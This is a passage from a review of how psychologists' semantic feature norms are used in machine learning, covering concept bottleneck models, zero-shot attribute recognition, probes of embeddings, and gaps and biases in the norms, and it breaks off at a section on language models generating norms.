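| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, with linear probes | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. The ordinary network, trained only to name species, also encoded the birds' attributes, but linear probes on it made about three times as many mistakes in predicting them as the bottleneck models did. When Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting some of the bottleneck models' wrong attribute predictions, the models' accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

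Both sets of attributes suit their task unusually well, because radiologists use the ten signs to grade arthritis and birdwatchers use traits like wing colour to tell species apart. But people who list the properties of a robin for a psychologist aren't trying to distinguish it from anything.

### Recognizing animals without training pictures

Koh and colleagues present their method as a return to an older idea. Earlier bottleneck models were mostly used to recognize things from very few examples, or from none, which is called zero-shot learning. For example, a model that has learned to detect stripes and hooves in pictures of other animals may be able to identify a zebra without having trained on one, if it has a table listing both as attributes of zebras.

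Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) built such a system in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. They collected over 30,000 photographs of fifty kinds of animal into a dataset called Animals with Attributes. They chose these fifty because psychologists already had a table of how strongly people associate each of 85 attributes with each animal.

The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2017), which hosts the current version of the dataset, credits the table to a 1991 paper by the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues and a 2006 paper by Charles Kemp and colleagues. A note with Kemp's data on a University of Washington page describes the table as "feature ratings primarily collected by Osherson et al." The best-known attribute table from psychology therefore contains ratings rather than listed features. Every animal has a value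 for every attribute, so the table lacks the ambiguous zeros that fill the McRae and CSLB norms.

ISTA also publishes scores for the current version, which has 37,322 photographs. The better of two methods by Lampert and colleagues identified 58.7 percent of the pictures of unseen animals with the original choice of test animals, and 46.1 percent with a newer choice. With ten animals in the test, guessing would get 10 percent. The newer choice is fairer because the image network that supplied the input had trained on ImageNet classes that included some of the original test animals.

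A method called label embedding reached 62.5 percent on the fairer test, which is much more accurate than predicting the attributes one at a time. It learns how well a picture matches a whole row of the table, so it produces no attribute predictions that a person could read and correct.

### Reading words from brain scans

In the same year, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues used the same two steps in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* to work out which word a person was thinking about. Nine people had been scanned while they looked at sixty words, each with a small drawing, and thought about the properties of each thing. The first step predicted a set of attributes from activity at 500 points in the brain, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The second step chose the word whose attributes were closest to the prediction.

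The attributes were answers to 218 questions, such as whether a thing is manmade and whether you can hold it. Crowd workers answered each question for each word on a scale from 1 to 5, so these data were also ratings. For comparison, the team described each word by how often it occurs with each of the 5,000 most frequent English words.

They trained the regression on 58 words and used it to match scans of the other two to the right words. It was right 80.9 percent of the time with the ratings and 69.7 percent with the word counts, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ratings' advantage nearly disappeared when the method had to pick the exact word from 941 nouns. It succeeded in 26 of 540 attempts with the ratings and 22 with the word counts, while guessing would succeed less than once on average. The near misses were mostly words closely related to the right one. When one participant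 thought about celery, for example, the method ranked *celery* fifth, after *beet*, *artichoke*, *grape* and *cabbage*.

Palatucci and colleagues also analysed how many mistakes the first step can make before the second goes wrong. Let R(z) be the share of possible classes within distance z of the predicted attributes. With n classes drawn at random, the chance that at least one of them is that close is

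G(z) = 1 − (1 − R(z))ⁿ.

If R(z) is 1 percent, the chance is about 40 percent with 50 classes and over 99 percent with 500. Adding classes therefore leaves less room for error, which is a problem for a bottleneck based on feature norms because the norms cover several hundred things, many from the same few categories.

### Listed features and vision networks

Listed features reached computer vision a few years later. In *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes*, Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2013) started from the 673 visual features in the McRae norms. They found 688,000 ImageNet pictures covering 516 of the norms' concepts. For each concept, two of the researchers looked at up to about a hundred pictures and chose the features that applied. They added features that McRae's participants had not listed for a concept, such as a car's bumper, and removed errors, such as scales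 for catfish, which eight participants had listed.

The resulting table has 412 attributes, with an average of 19 per concept. About 14.5 of those 19 are not listed for that concept in the norms. Participants supplied much of the vocabulary, but the researchers added most of the table's entries.

Silberer and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 350 attributes that the pictures could support, then averaged the predictions over all the pictures of a concept to describe the word. They tested whether people also associate words that have similar descriptions, but didn't use the attributes to classify anything. For 435 word pairs, the predicted attributes had a correlation of 0.23 with the strength of the association, compared with 0.25 for the visual features that McRae's participants had listed. Both correlations are low, but they are close, so the classifiers recovered most of what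 the human lists could contribute to this test. The best combination of predicted attributes with information from text reached 0.30. In a later paper, *Visually Grounded Meaning Representations*, the same team enlarged the set to 600 attributes.

Devereux, Clarke and Tyler (2018), in *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information*, connected a vision network to nearly complete norms. They removed the last layer of a version of AlexNet, which had a unit for each of 1,000 object labels. In such a layer, a banana is no more similar to a tangerine than to a motorcycle. They replaced it with a network that has a unit for each of 2,469 CSLB features, so that things that share many features produce similar patterns.

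The feature units also influence one another over twenty time steps. At step t, the input to unit n is

xₙ(t) = c (Σᵢ wₙᵢ aᵢ(t − 1) + bₙ) + (1 − c) xₙ(t − 1),

where aᵢ is the activation of another unit or of one of sixty numbers that summarize the picture, w and b are learned weights, and c controls how fast the input changes. The unit's activation is σ(xₙ(t)), the same function that turns a probe's output into a probability. A picture of a bird can thus activate *has wings*, which in turn helps to activate features that usually go with wings.

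Devereux, Clarke and Tyler trained the network on one picture for each of 627 concepts, until at least 95 percent of the features it should activate had reached an activation of 0.7. They then studied its responses to 131 of the same pictures, so the results don't show that it could predict the features of a new object. The results do show that visual features and widely shared ones became active first, and that distinctive and non-visual features relied more on the activity of other features.

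The purpose was to model the brain. In scans of sixteen people naming pictures, the layers of the vision network best matched activity in early visual areas, and the last steps of the feature network best matched activity in the perirhinal cortex, which helps people tell similar objects apart. A system that infers features from one another may be a reasonable model of how people recall facts about a banana, but it would be risky as a bottleneck because it could give an unusual object the features typical of its kind.

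### Training on features instead of labels

In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained two AlexNets on 330,000 images from 86 categories, one to output the category and the other to output all of that category's features in the Leuven norms. These norms also consist of features that people listed.

People then compared things three at a time and judged which were most alike. The network trained on features predicted these judgements better than the one trained on labels, and its internal representations better matched the similarities people perceived among the images. Suresh and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the brain's visual system produces general-purpose representations of what things are like, not just classifications.

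The result doesn't show that the individual features mattered. If all the pictures in a category share one row of features, the rows contain no information about a picture beyond its category. Unlike the labels, however, the rows encode which categories resemble each other. A network trained on meaningless codes with the same similarities between categories might agree with people just as well. Training one as a control would show whether the names of the features contribute anything.

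The table compares the attribute sets and what the models used them for.

| Attribute set | Where the values came from | What the attributes determine |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bird attributes | Annotations of photographs | Species |
| 10 signs of arthritis | Radiologists' grades for each X-ray | Severity |
| 85 animal attributes | Ratings | Animal with no training pictures |
| 218 questions about words | Ratings | Word a person is thinking about |
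| 412 visual attributes | McRae's lists, much extended by researchers | Similarity between words |
| 2,469 CSLB features | Lists | No label |
| Leuven features | Lists | No label |

None of these systems uses the McRae or CSLB norms as a true bottleneck, where the label depends only on the listed features. The systems that choose a label use ratings or annotations instead.

### True of the kind, false of the picture

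Feature norms describe kinds of things, but the attributes in a bottleneck model must describe what is in a particular picture. Ducks fly and bananas are yellow, for example, but a picture may show a sleeping duck or green bananas.

The bird attributes used by Koh and colleagues have the same weakness, even though people annotated each photograph separately. Because these annotations were noisy, the team gave every bird the majority value for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. A network could therefore get every attribute right by recognizing the species and outputting that species' values. An attribute error of 3 percent is good evidence that g can predict these values, but weaker evidence that its wing-color predictions depend on the wings in the photograph.

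It also becomes unclear what value a person should enter as a correction. For a crow with white wings, the true value would move the model away from the right species. The X-rays don't have this problem, because radiologists graded the signs separately in each image.

Silberer and colleagues trained their classifiers in the same way, treating every picture of a concept as an example of all its attributes. For a single picture of a motorcycle, the predictions included *is black*, *is blue*, *is red* and *is white*, along with *has 2 legs*. The colours fairly describe motorcycles in general, but the legs do not. Averaging over hundreds of pictures hides such errors when the aim is to describe a word, but a bottleneck model has to predict attributes for one picture at a time.

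Many listed features are not visible. The CSLB norms include *is loud* and *is expensive*, and *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) gives *is attracted by shiny objects* as an example from the Leuven norms. A network can predict such a feature only from things that go with it, usually the kind of object in the picture. It then infers the attribute from the label, whereas a bottleneck model is supposed to infer the label from the attributes. Keeping only the visual features avoids this but leaves 673 of McRae's 2,526, and even some of those are usually hidden, such as a plum's pit, which most pictures don't show.

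### Features that everything has, or only one thing

Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is in principle enough to give each of McRae's 541 concepts a different row. Real features are much less efficient because they occur together. For example, knowing that something has feathers, wings and a beak adds little to knowing that it is a bird.

Distinctive features would separate the birds, but they are hard to use. Most of the McRae features were listed for only one concept, so each of these features has exactly the same examples as its concept. A classifier for such a feature is therefore just a classifier for the concept's label, and can't help with new concepts.

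The most useful features for a bottleneck belong to several classes, so that the model can learn them from varied examples, and also distinguish classes that otherwise look alike. For birds, *has webbed feet* is a good example. However, few McRae features belong to enough concepts, and many of those that do simply mark a category. Făgărășan and colleagues pointed out, for example, that the norms have few features that distinguish a jar from a bucket. Gaps in the norms can also make two concepts look different when people merely forgot to mention a feature for one of them.

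### Information that slips through

A bottleneck can also separate classes that it shouldn't be able to separate. In the example with four animals, horses and donkeys have the same row. But g outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so it might usually give *has hooves* a value of 0.90 for horses and 0.96 for donkeys. If f learns from these numbers, it can treat anything above 0.93 as a donkey.

The model now answers correctly, but the explanation is misleading. A person reading the attributes sees an animal with hooves in both cases and can't tell what decided the answer. If someone confirms that a horse has hooves by changing 0.90 to 1, this correction makes the model answer "donkey" instead.

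Researchers call this leakage. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), it can arise when g and f train together and the attributes remain continuous numbers. The predicted attributes can then carry information about the label beyond whether each attribute is present. The independent version avoids this problem in the hooves example because f learns from the true table, in which the two rows are identical.

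Leakage may explain part of the results on birds. Joint training, the only version that lets errors on the label reshape the attributes, reduced the share of misclassified birds from about 24 percent to 20. But the sequential version could also have used small differences between predicted attribute values, and it did no better than the independent version. The error rates alone aren't enough to determine how much information leaked.

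*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used methods for explaining trained networks to examine how bottleneck models derive attributes from the input. It found that the attributes did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and concluded that bottleneck models in their existing form may not be very useful. Labels that describe whole classes would be one cause of such a result, since training on them does not require the network to find a wing before it predicts the wing's colour.

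*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that represents the correlations between attributes with a multivariate normal distribution. When a person corrects one attribute, the model can then adjust others that tend to go with it. This would suit feature norms in one way, because many of their features occur together and a person could not check hundreds of values. But it would also repeat a familiar mistake, since marking a penguin as having feathers would make *flies* more probable.

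### Attributes written by a language model

A bottleneck model normally needs pictures that someone has labelled for every attribute. Label-free bottlenecks need neither these labels nor norms. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes one of them, LF-CBM. A language model writes a list of attributes for the task, and a filter shortens it. The system then uses CLIP, an image-and-caption model, to score how well each picture matches each attribute, and trains a layer on top of a frozen vision network to reproduce these scores. A linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, predicts the picture's class from the reproduced scores.

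This avoids two of the difficulties with norms. Users can tailor the list to the classes, for example by asking for visible differences between horses and donkeys. Each picture also gets its own scores, so a green banana need not count as yellow just because bananas usually are.

But the scores are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not detect what is in a picture. In tests by Yang and colleagues, CLIP did well at choosing a thing's colour but poorly at choosing a listed adjective from the much larger McRae set, so its reliability may depend on the kind of attribute.

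The scores are also harder to correct than a yes or no, because they are standardized numbers with no natural value for "present". A person who sees that the score for *has hooves* is wrong still has to decide which number to put in its place. Listed features are easier to correct, because a 1 in the norms means that enough people mentioned the feature. But that 1 describes a kind of animal, so someone would still have to label the individual pictures.

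## What do the norms leave out, and how does that distort results?

Feature norms record what people said about things, but researchers often train and score models as if the norms recorded what is true of those things. The norms may include a feature that few members of a kind have and omit one that all of them have. The choice of concepts, the task, the editing and the participants also affect which features are listed. Each of these can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

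### Features that people don't mention

The McRae norms list teeth as a feature of tigers but not of cats. The participants knew that cats have teeth, but a tiger's teeth are more worth mentioning. McRae's team observed that people tend to list information that distinguishes a thing from similar things. Reuter considers this one of the two main influences on what people list, along with typicality, meaning how many members of the kind have the feature. Sharpness is typical of knives and distinguishes them from many other things. Teeth are just as typical of cats but don't distinguish them from other animals.

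Suppose a set of norms includes 40 animals that lay eggs, but participants listed *lays eggs* for only 25 of them. A probe that picks out exactly the 40 egg-layers is correct, but scoring it against the norms counts 15 of its answers as false positives. Its precision is 25/40 = 0.625 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.77.

Now suppose the labels are complete, and a worse probe finds 30 of the 40 egg-layers and wrongly adds 8 other concepts. Its precision is 0.79 and its recall 0.75, which also gives an F1 of 0.77. The same score can therefore result from missing labels or missing knowledge. With the incomplete labels, a probe could get a perfect score by learning which animals people describe as laying eggs, while missing the other 15 egg-layers.

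In general, if people listed a feature for a share r of the concepts that have it, a probe that is always right gets

F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

The table applies this formula to the invented example and to three gaps that researchers have counted in the CSLB norms.

| Feature | Concepts that have it | Concepts listed with it | F1 of a probe that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| lays eggs (invented) | 40 | 25 | 0.77 |
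| has teeth | 67 | 45 | 0.80 |
| has two legs (birds only) | 36 | 16 | 0.62 |
| can breathe (animals only) | 152 | 6 | 0.08 |

Behavioural tests have the same problem. Apidianaki and Garí Soler checked BERT's predictions for 90 nouns. The most probable word matched an adjective listed in the norms for only 15, but both human judges accepted it for 39. Omissions explain only part of the difference. BERT sometimes chose a synonym of a listed adjective, such as *deadly* instead of *lethal* for a bomb. Accepting an adjective is also easier than thinking of it.

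McRae's team defended the absence of very general features, writing that it "may actually be a strength" because such features seem to play little part in recognizing objects or using language (quoted in Recchia and Jones, 2012, *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*). This is a good reason for a psychologist to leave them out, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model encodes the fact that cats have teeth.

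In a bottleneck model, an omission from the norms can make a true correction harmful. A model that used the McRae rows for *tiger* and *cat* could separate the two partly by *has teeth*, which is listed for *tiger* but not for *cat*. If someone saw a photograph of a yawning cat and changed that attribute from 0 to 1, the model would become more likely to answer "tiger".

When a probe and the norms disagree about a concept, researchers can ask people to judge whether the norms lack a label or the network lacks knowledge. For example, if the probe marks 15 concepts as egg-laying that the norms do not, and people confirm that they lay eggs, the probe was right. But checking only the disagreements can only raise the probe's score, so the same people should also judge a random sample of the other labels. Datasets avoid this problem if people have already verified which concepts lack each feature.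 Some researchers instead use a language model to fill in missing labels.

### Features that depend on the choice of concepts

*Dandelion* was the only flower in the McRae norms, so *is a flower* had the highest possible distinctiveness, 1. Devereux and colleagues added four more flowers. If people listed *is a flower* for all five, its distinctiveness falls to 0.2 solely because the norms include more flowers.

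The choice of concepts also determines which features researchers can test. Lucy and Gauthier required at least five concepts with a given feature, so they couldn't have tested *is a flower* with the McRae norms, which include fewer than five flowers. An average score for taxonomic features therefore depends partly on which categories happen to have enough concepts in the norms.

The concepts that lack a feature matter too. In a set with no bats, insects, aeroplanes or flightless birds, *flies* and *is a bird* would apply to exactly the same concepts, so a probe's score couldn't show which of the two features the probe had learned.

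Norms also tend to cover concrete, unambiguous words. Devereux and colleagues took some of their extra concepts from words with high concreteness ratings. They tried to avoid ambiguous names and clarified the ones they kept, as in *seal (animal)*. A probe that works on such a list may do worse on ordinary text, where many words are abstract or ambiguous.

As a remedy, Devereux and colleagues included at least one closely related concept for each concept wherever they could. Researchers who compare two existing sets can also recalculate distinctiveness using only the concepts in both. Otherwise, a difference between the sets may come from concepts that appear in only one of them.

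### Features that are hard to put into words

Feature norms leave out what people can't easily put into words. A person may recognize a pear by its outline, for example, without being able to describe that outline. This may be one reason the McRae norms cover the senses so unevenly. In *Many speakers, many worlds*, Herbelot and Vecchi (2016) count 2,330 concept-feature pairs for visible form or surface, but only 242 for touch, 143 for sound, 84 for taste and 24 for smell. Part of the imbalance reflects the concepts themselves, since few tools or vehicles have a characteristic smell. But Herbelot and Vecchi note that English also puts less emphasis on the senses with the fewest pairs.

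An abstract word like *law* is obviously connected with courthouses, crime and justice, but it is difficult to express the connection in a short statement like *has wings*. Recchia and Jones argue that if only such statements count as features, abstract words will inevitably have fewer than concrete words.

They therefore collected descriptions through an online game. Participants gave up to ten clues, in any form, to help a future player guess a word. At least thirty people described each of 550 words, 177 of them abstract. The free format was easier for participants, but the researchers had trouble agreeing on how to classify the clues. For example, *spoon* as a clue for *bowl* could be another member of the same category or something found with bowls. They settled on a partial scheme that left out several important types of clue, including functions.

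People may also prefer features they can picture. In *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings*, Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues suggest that someone asked about a beaver imagines one and lists its flat tail, buck teeth and brown fur before facts such as that it builds dams. They tested this on the 4,436 concepts in Buchanan and colleagues' norms, using ratings of how concrete each word is. More concrete words tended to get more concrete features, with a correlation of 0.83, but Pattullo and colleagues conclude that listed features are more concrete overall than the words they describe.

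The evidence for that conclusion is weak. It rests on a regression intercept of 2.78, which they interpret as the concreteness of the features listed for a word whose own concreteness is zero. But according to a note to their results, they centred the predictors on their means, in which case zero stands for a word of average concreteness. The feature averages also seem to be on a different scale from the word ratings. Another of their regressions, also with centred predictors, has an intercept of 6.45, which would be an impossible average on the five-point scale of the original ratings. The idea is plausible for a word like *justice*, which makes people think of judges and courtrooms. A fair test would compare each word with its features on a single scale.

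This bias affects the comparison between models trained on pictures and models trained on text. Oneata and colleagues found that SigLIP and Gemma predict listed features about equally well. But their test included only features that people had put into words, so visual detail without a name couldn't count in SigLIP's favour. Their result therefore shows only that the two models are about equal on human knowledge that people readily express.

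A bottleneck model has a similar limitation. If the clearest difference between two animals is in their build and nobody can name it, a model restricted to listed attributes can use that difference only if it leaks into the scores for those attributes.

Rating norms help capture sensory information because people can rate how strongly they experience coffee through smell without describing the smell. When people instead choose the odd one out of three objects, they don't have to describe anything. But their choices don't show which feature decided the answer, and the main attraction of feature norms is that they name the features.

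### What the editing adds and removes

Cut-offs make features near the threshold unreliable. Suppose 15 percent of people would mention whiskers when describing an otter, and 15 percent would when describing a seal. If thirty people describe each animal independently, each animal has a 48 percent chance of reaching McRae's threshold of five mentions. There is therefore a 50 percent chance that only one of the two ends up with whiskers in the norms. A probe trained on such labels is partly trained to predict random variation in the participants' answers.

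With the CSLB threshold of two, the chance of different labels in this example falls to 9 percent. But a lower threshold lets in more personal impressions. Two of the thirty people who described a turtle called it shy, and two called it graceful.

The splitting rule can skew the columns for features that people usually omit. Two people wrote that a turtle has a small head, and the software also recorded them as saying that it has a head. They are the only people recorded under *has a head* in the sample that Devereux and colleagues print. A column filled in this way would mostly contain animals with unusual heads. A probe trained on it might learn to detect unusual heads, and its score would be weak evidence about whether the model encodes having a head.

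Splitting also creates features that imply others, since anything that *has four wheels* also *has wheels*. A method that predicts the whole row at once then gets credit twice for the same information.

Relation words matter when researchers select features by their wording. Apidianaki and Garí Soler, for example, tested adjectives from McRae features that begin with *is*. The same selection from the finished CSLB norms would miss *lethal*, because the CSLB editors merged *is lethal* into *does kill*. The menu of relation words can have a similar effect, because one participant may choose *is* and write *slow* while another chooses *does* and writes *move slowly*.

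Researchers can often check for these effects without collecting new data. Devereux and colleagues published the wordings behind each feature, and Antal and de Almeida published their participants' raw responses. Researchers can use these data to repeat an analysis at several cut-offs, both with and without the features that splitting added. If the same model performs best each time, the editing probably doesn't explain the result.

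### Whose descriptions are they?

The people who described the CSLB concepts were right-handed native speakers of British English, aged 18 to 40, from the research centre's pool of volunteers. Some took part in eleven sessions, so a single person could help describe 330 concepts. That person's habits, such as always mentioning what something is made of, would then affect a large part of the table.

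Descriptions also depend on place and time. Devereux and colleagues considered only 490 of McRae's 541 concepts suitable for British participants. In Snodgrass and Vanderwart's drawings, published in 1980, the ashtray was given the same name by every participant. Antal and de Almeida found only 60 percent agreement on its name among their participants, nearly all of them in the United States, and think this is because ashtrays have become less familiar.

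Researchers have made feature norms in at least seven other languages, including Dutch, Chinese and Finnish. Speakers of English, Italian and Spanish describe concrete things in broadly similar ways, with some differences. Broad results, such as the finding that taxonomic features are easier to predict than colours, may therefore carry over to other languages, but individual labels may not. Even within English, British people would probably say that a football is round, while Americans might describe the pointed ball used in their own game. A model that had learned American usage could then be marked wrong on *is round* even though its answer was correct for an American football.

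Norms also exist for children, older adults and blind people. Those from blind people are particularly relevant to models trained only on text, which also lack visual input. Blind people respond to colour concepts similarly to sighted people, but they may not list the same features, since someone can know that bananas are yellow without thinking to mention it. Researchers could train the same probes on lists from blind and sighted participants. If a text model did much better on the lists from blind people, its low scores on other norms might partly reflect what sighted people choose to mention.

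The practical remedy is to use norms from the population whose language or judgements the model should match. Where no such norms exist, researchers can ask a small group from that population to check the labels. They can also test whether a result holds for the features that two groups of participants both listed.

### Words against pictures

When Antal and de Almeida compared norms from words and pictures, their line drawings produced fewer distinctive features than words did. The table also includes the larger picture set and the numbers of shared features. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

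| Norms | What participants saw | Shared features per object | Distinctive features per object | Share that is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | Words | 7.9 | 6.9 | 47% |
| CSLB | Words | 10.5 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Larger picture set | Colour pictures, some with a setting | 4.0 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Antal and de Almeida | Line drawings | 10.8 | 3.0 | 22% |

People listed more than twice as many distinctive features for words as for either kind of picture, which fits Antal and de Almeida's view that pictures lead people to list general visual properties. But distinctive features make up about the same share of all features in the larger picture set as in the CSLB norms. Only the line drawings have a clearly different share, which suggests that something other than the use of pictures is responsible.

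Besides the limit of three answers, the limit of one word per answer may have contributed. Single words are more likely than phrases to recur across objects. Someone who would have written *used for cutting bread* has to write something like *cut*, which also fits scissors and saws. The number of concepts can't explain the difference. The line drawings are the smallest of the four sets, and a feature has fewer chances to recur among fewer objects, so more features should have looked distinctive.

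The totals for the larger picture set may also be low because each object received fewer answers. About thirty people described each picture, with five features each, which gives roughly 150 answers per object. The line drawings received 300. With fewer answers, fewer features reach the comparison's threshold of five people. Antal and de Almeida instead attribute the low totals to the detailed pictures, which may have drawn attention to the setting. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

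The 71 percent share of visual features among the answers to the line drawings is also hard to interpret. Antal and de Almeida assigned each word to the sense people most associate with it, according to the Lancaster norms. This scheme has no category for functions, so a word for what a tool does has to be assigned to vision, touch or another sense. They didn't apply the same coding to the norms based on words, so the figure doesn't show that pictures made people's answers more visual.

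The sets agree better on which objects are alike. Similarities between objects in the line-drawing norms had a rank correlation of 0.66 with those in the CSLB norms, 0.64 with those in McRae's and 0.60 with those in the larger picture set. The line-drawing norms thus agree less with the other picture-based set than with either word-based set.

Antal and de Almeida also tested whether their features apply to more realistic images. Students saw a picture and a word for a fifth of a second and decided whether the two were related. The pictures ranged from line drawings to photographs of whole scenes. Depending on the type of picture, students accepted 89 to 92 percent of the most frequently listed features and 86 to 89 percent of less frequent ones. The features don't seem to depend on the drawings, although the unrelated pairs in the test, such as *soap* with a pumpkin, were easy to reject.

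For ordinary probes, the difference in distinctive features hardly matters, because researchers usually drop features that apply to fewer than five concepts. It matters more for methods that must identify the exact concept from its features, and for bottleneck models, which need features that separate similar things. A higher share of visual features could also change which model has the highest average score, at least where image and text embeddings have different strengths, as Collell and Moens found.

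To measure the effect of pictures alone, researchers would have to give words to one group and pictures to another, with the same instructions and the same number of answers. Until someone does that, reporting scores separately for each type of feature is safer than relying on one average.

### Typical features and true ones

The norms don't record how many members of a kind have a listed feature. Herbelot and Vecchi added this information to the McRae norms. They had three native English speakers, all computer science students, judge each of the 7,257 concept-feature pairs. Each student spent up to twenty hours on the task. The table shows the five quantity labels, with Herbelot and Vecchi's examples for *tricycle*.

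| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| all | There are no exceptions, or none that the student has heard of | has three wheels |
| most | A majority has the feature, or nearly everything does but the student knows of exceptions | used by children |
| some | No special instructions | is small |
| few | Only known exceptions have the feature | used for transportation |
| no | Nothing of this kind has the feature | a bike |

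When in doubt, the students were to choose the weaker label. A sixth label covered features of the kind as a whole, such as the beaver being a symbol of Canada.

The labels are not fully accurate either. Only adult female ducks lay eggs, but people often agree that all ducks do, because the general statement "ducks lay eggs" sounds right. Herbelot and Vecchi suspect that this sometimes affected their students too. One student chose *all* for more than 70 percent of the pairs, far more than the other two.

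To measure agreement, Herbelot and Vecchi used weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ,

where oᵢⱼ is how often one student chose label i and another chose label j, eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They assigned 100 percent to *all*, 95 to *most*, 35 to *some*, 5 to *few* and 0 to *no*, so confusing *all* with *most* costs 5 points and confusing *all* with *some* costs 65.

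The average kappa was 0.45. This is slightly inflated, because the percentages were chosen to give the highest agreement. With percentages from an earlier study, it was 0.40. Agreement was highest for taxonomic features (0.57) and visible form (0.49), lower for colour (0.34) and lowest for sound (0.19). Some disagreements were about meaning. For *missile explodes*, the three students chose *some*, *most* and *all*, perhaps because one was thinking of the missiles that actually explode and the others of what missiles are built to do.

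Production frequency is not a good substitute for these labels, since its rank correlation with the share of members that have the feature was below 0.3. This seems to contradict Reuter's claim that typicality is probably the most important predictor of how often people name a feature. But Herbelot and Vecchi compared only features that people had listed, nearly all of which apply to at least some members. Typicality may better explain why people list fur but never wheels for a cat than why they list fur more often than a tail.

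Many listed features are far from universal. Apidianaki and Garí Soler used these labels to divide the noun-adjective pairs in the norms. In 788 pairs, the adjective described nearly everything the noun names. The other 808 had weaker labels. For *red apple*, one student chose *most* and the other two chose *some*.

If the norms list "is red" for apple, a bottleneck model that treats every listed feature as present would train on green apples labelled as red. A probe trained on 0/1 labels has a milder version of this problem, because the labels don't distinguish a feature of some apples from a feature of all strawberries. The probe's errors may partly reflect this missing distinction.

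In *Building a shared world*, Herbelot and Vecchi (2015) kept these differences by converting the labels to numbers, then trained a regression to predict the numbers from a word's embedding. In their example row for *horse*, the values are 1 for *a mammal*, 0.95 for *has four legs*, 0.35 for *is brown* and 0 for *is scaly*.

This method still doesn't solve the problem of omission. Herbelot and Vecchi gave every unlisted feature a 0, the same value as *no*, so the row for *cat* would imply that no cat has teeth. They tested their predictions only on pairs that someone had labelled, which keeps false zeros out of the score but not out of the training data. They also used a second dataset in which a zero does mean *no*, because annotators had judged all 54 features for each of 72 animals.

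### Descriptions made for the occasion

Some psychologists dispute that people have such features in mind. Someone asked about a duck may imagine one, think about what the researcher wants, and make up a description on the spot rather than consult a stored list. *Has webbed feet* would then be part of the description but not part of the person's concept of a duck. Recchia and Jones accept much of this, warning that norms are not a verbatim readout of what is in the mind.

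People's answers depend on the method used to collect them, which supports the objection. People asked for clues to a guessing game are likely to give different answers from people asked for physical properties, and one-word answers differ from phrases. If people were reading out a fixed list, the method should matter less.

Explanations that appeal to salience can also be circular. Reuter points out that "salience" has no accepted definition, and that some researchers treat a feature as salient if people produce it in tasks like these. On that definition, salience can't explain why people produce the feature.

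Defenders reply that the norms are useful even if they aren't a readout of mental representations, because regularities in people's descriptions predict behaviour in other tasks. In the lexical decision task, for example, people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They tend to be faster for words with many listed features, even though the task doesn't ask them to describe anything.

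Recchia and Jones tested how far this extends. Having more features sped up responses to the most concrete words but not to abstract words, which got faster responses when many other words appeared in similar contexts in text. The defence is therefore strongest for concrete words like those in the McRae and CSLB norms. It also concerns the number of features rather than their content. People may recognize *duck* quickly because they know a lot about ducks, whether or not they store webbed feet as a separate item.

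A successful probe for *has webbed feet* supports only the conclusion that a model's embeddings contain information about which things people describe this way, not that the model and people share a mental list. To claim a closer resemblance, researchers can check whether the models that best predict the norms also predict reaction times or odd-one-out choices, which don't depend on how people describe things.

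## Can language models complete or replace human norms?

Collecting norms takes many participants and much editing, so researchers have begun using language models for parts of the work. A model can list features for new concepts, as participants do in the property-listing task. It can also check whether each feature applies to each concept, which fills in features that participants left out. Finally, it can rate words on fixed dimensions, such as concreteness.

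### Writing the lists

Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, had GPT-3 list features for all 1,854 THINGS concepts. They gave it three example questions, such as "What are the properties of a chair?", each answered with features from the McRae norms, and then asked about a new concept. They repeated this thirty times per concept with different examples, so that the number of runs that produced a feature could stand in for production frequency. Software split and merged the answers much as human editors do, and a filter removed features that appeared in very few of a concept's runs.

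| | McRae | CSLB | GPT-3, unfiltered | GPT-3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 541 | 638 | 1,854 | 1,854 |
| Features per concept | 13.4 | 35.5 | 102.1 | 67.4 |
| Concepts per feature | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 10.7 |

Before filtering, GPT-3's features were shared by about as few concepts as McRae's, so the overlap in the last column comes mostly from the filter.

On the 317 concepts that all three sets share, similarities based on GPT-3's lists correlated at 0.62 with human similarity scores, compared with 0.63 for the CSLB norms and 0.56 for McRae's. GPT-3's lists and the human ones also explained largely the same variation in those scores. GPT-3's mix of feature types was closer to McRae's than to CSLB's, perhaps because the examples it was given came from McRae. Hansen and Hebart acknowledge that these examples may have led GPT-3 to mimic how people list features instead of producing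 lists that reflect its knowledge.

They did not systematically check whether individual features were true, and a similarity test can't replace such a check. If GPT-3 wrongly gave every animal a tail, its features would make animals look more alike. People also see animals as alike, so the test could miss the error. The 317 concepts also already had published norms, so GPT-3 may have seen some of the human lists in training.

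### Checking every pair

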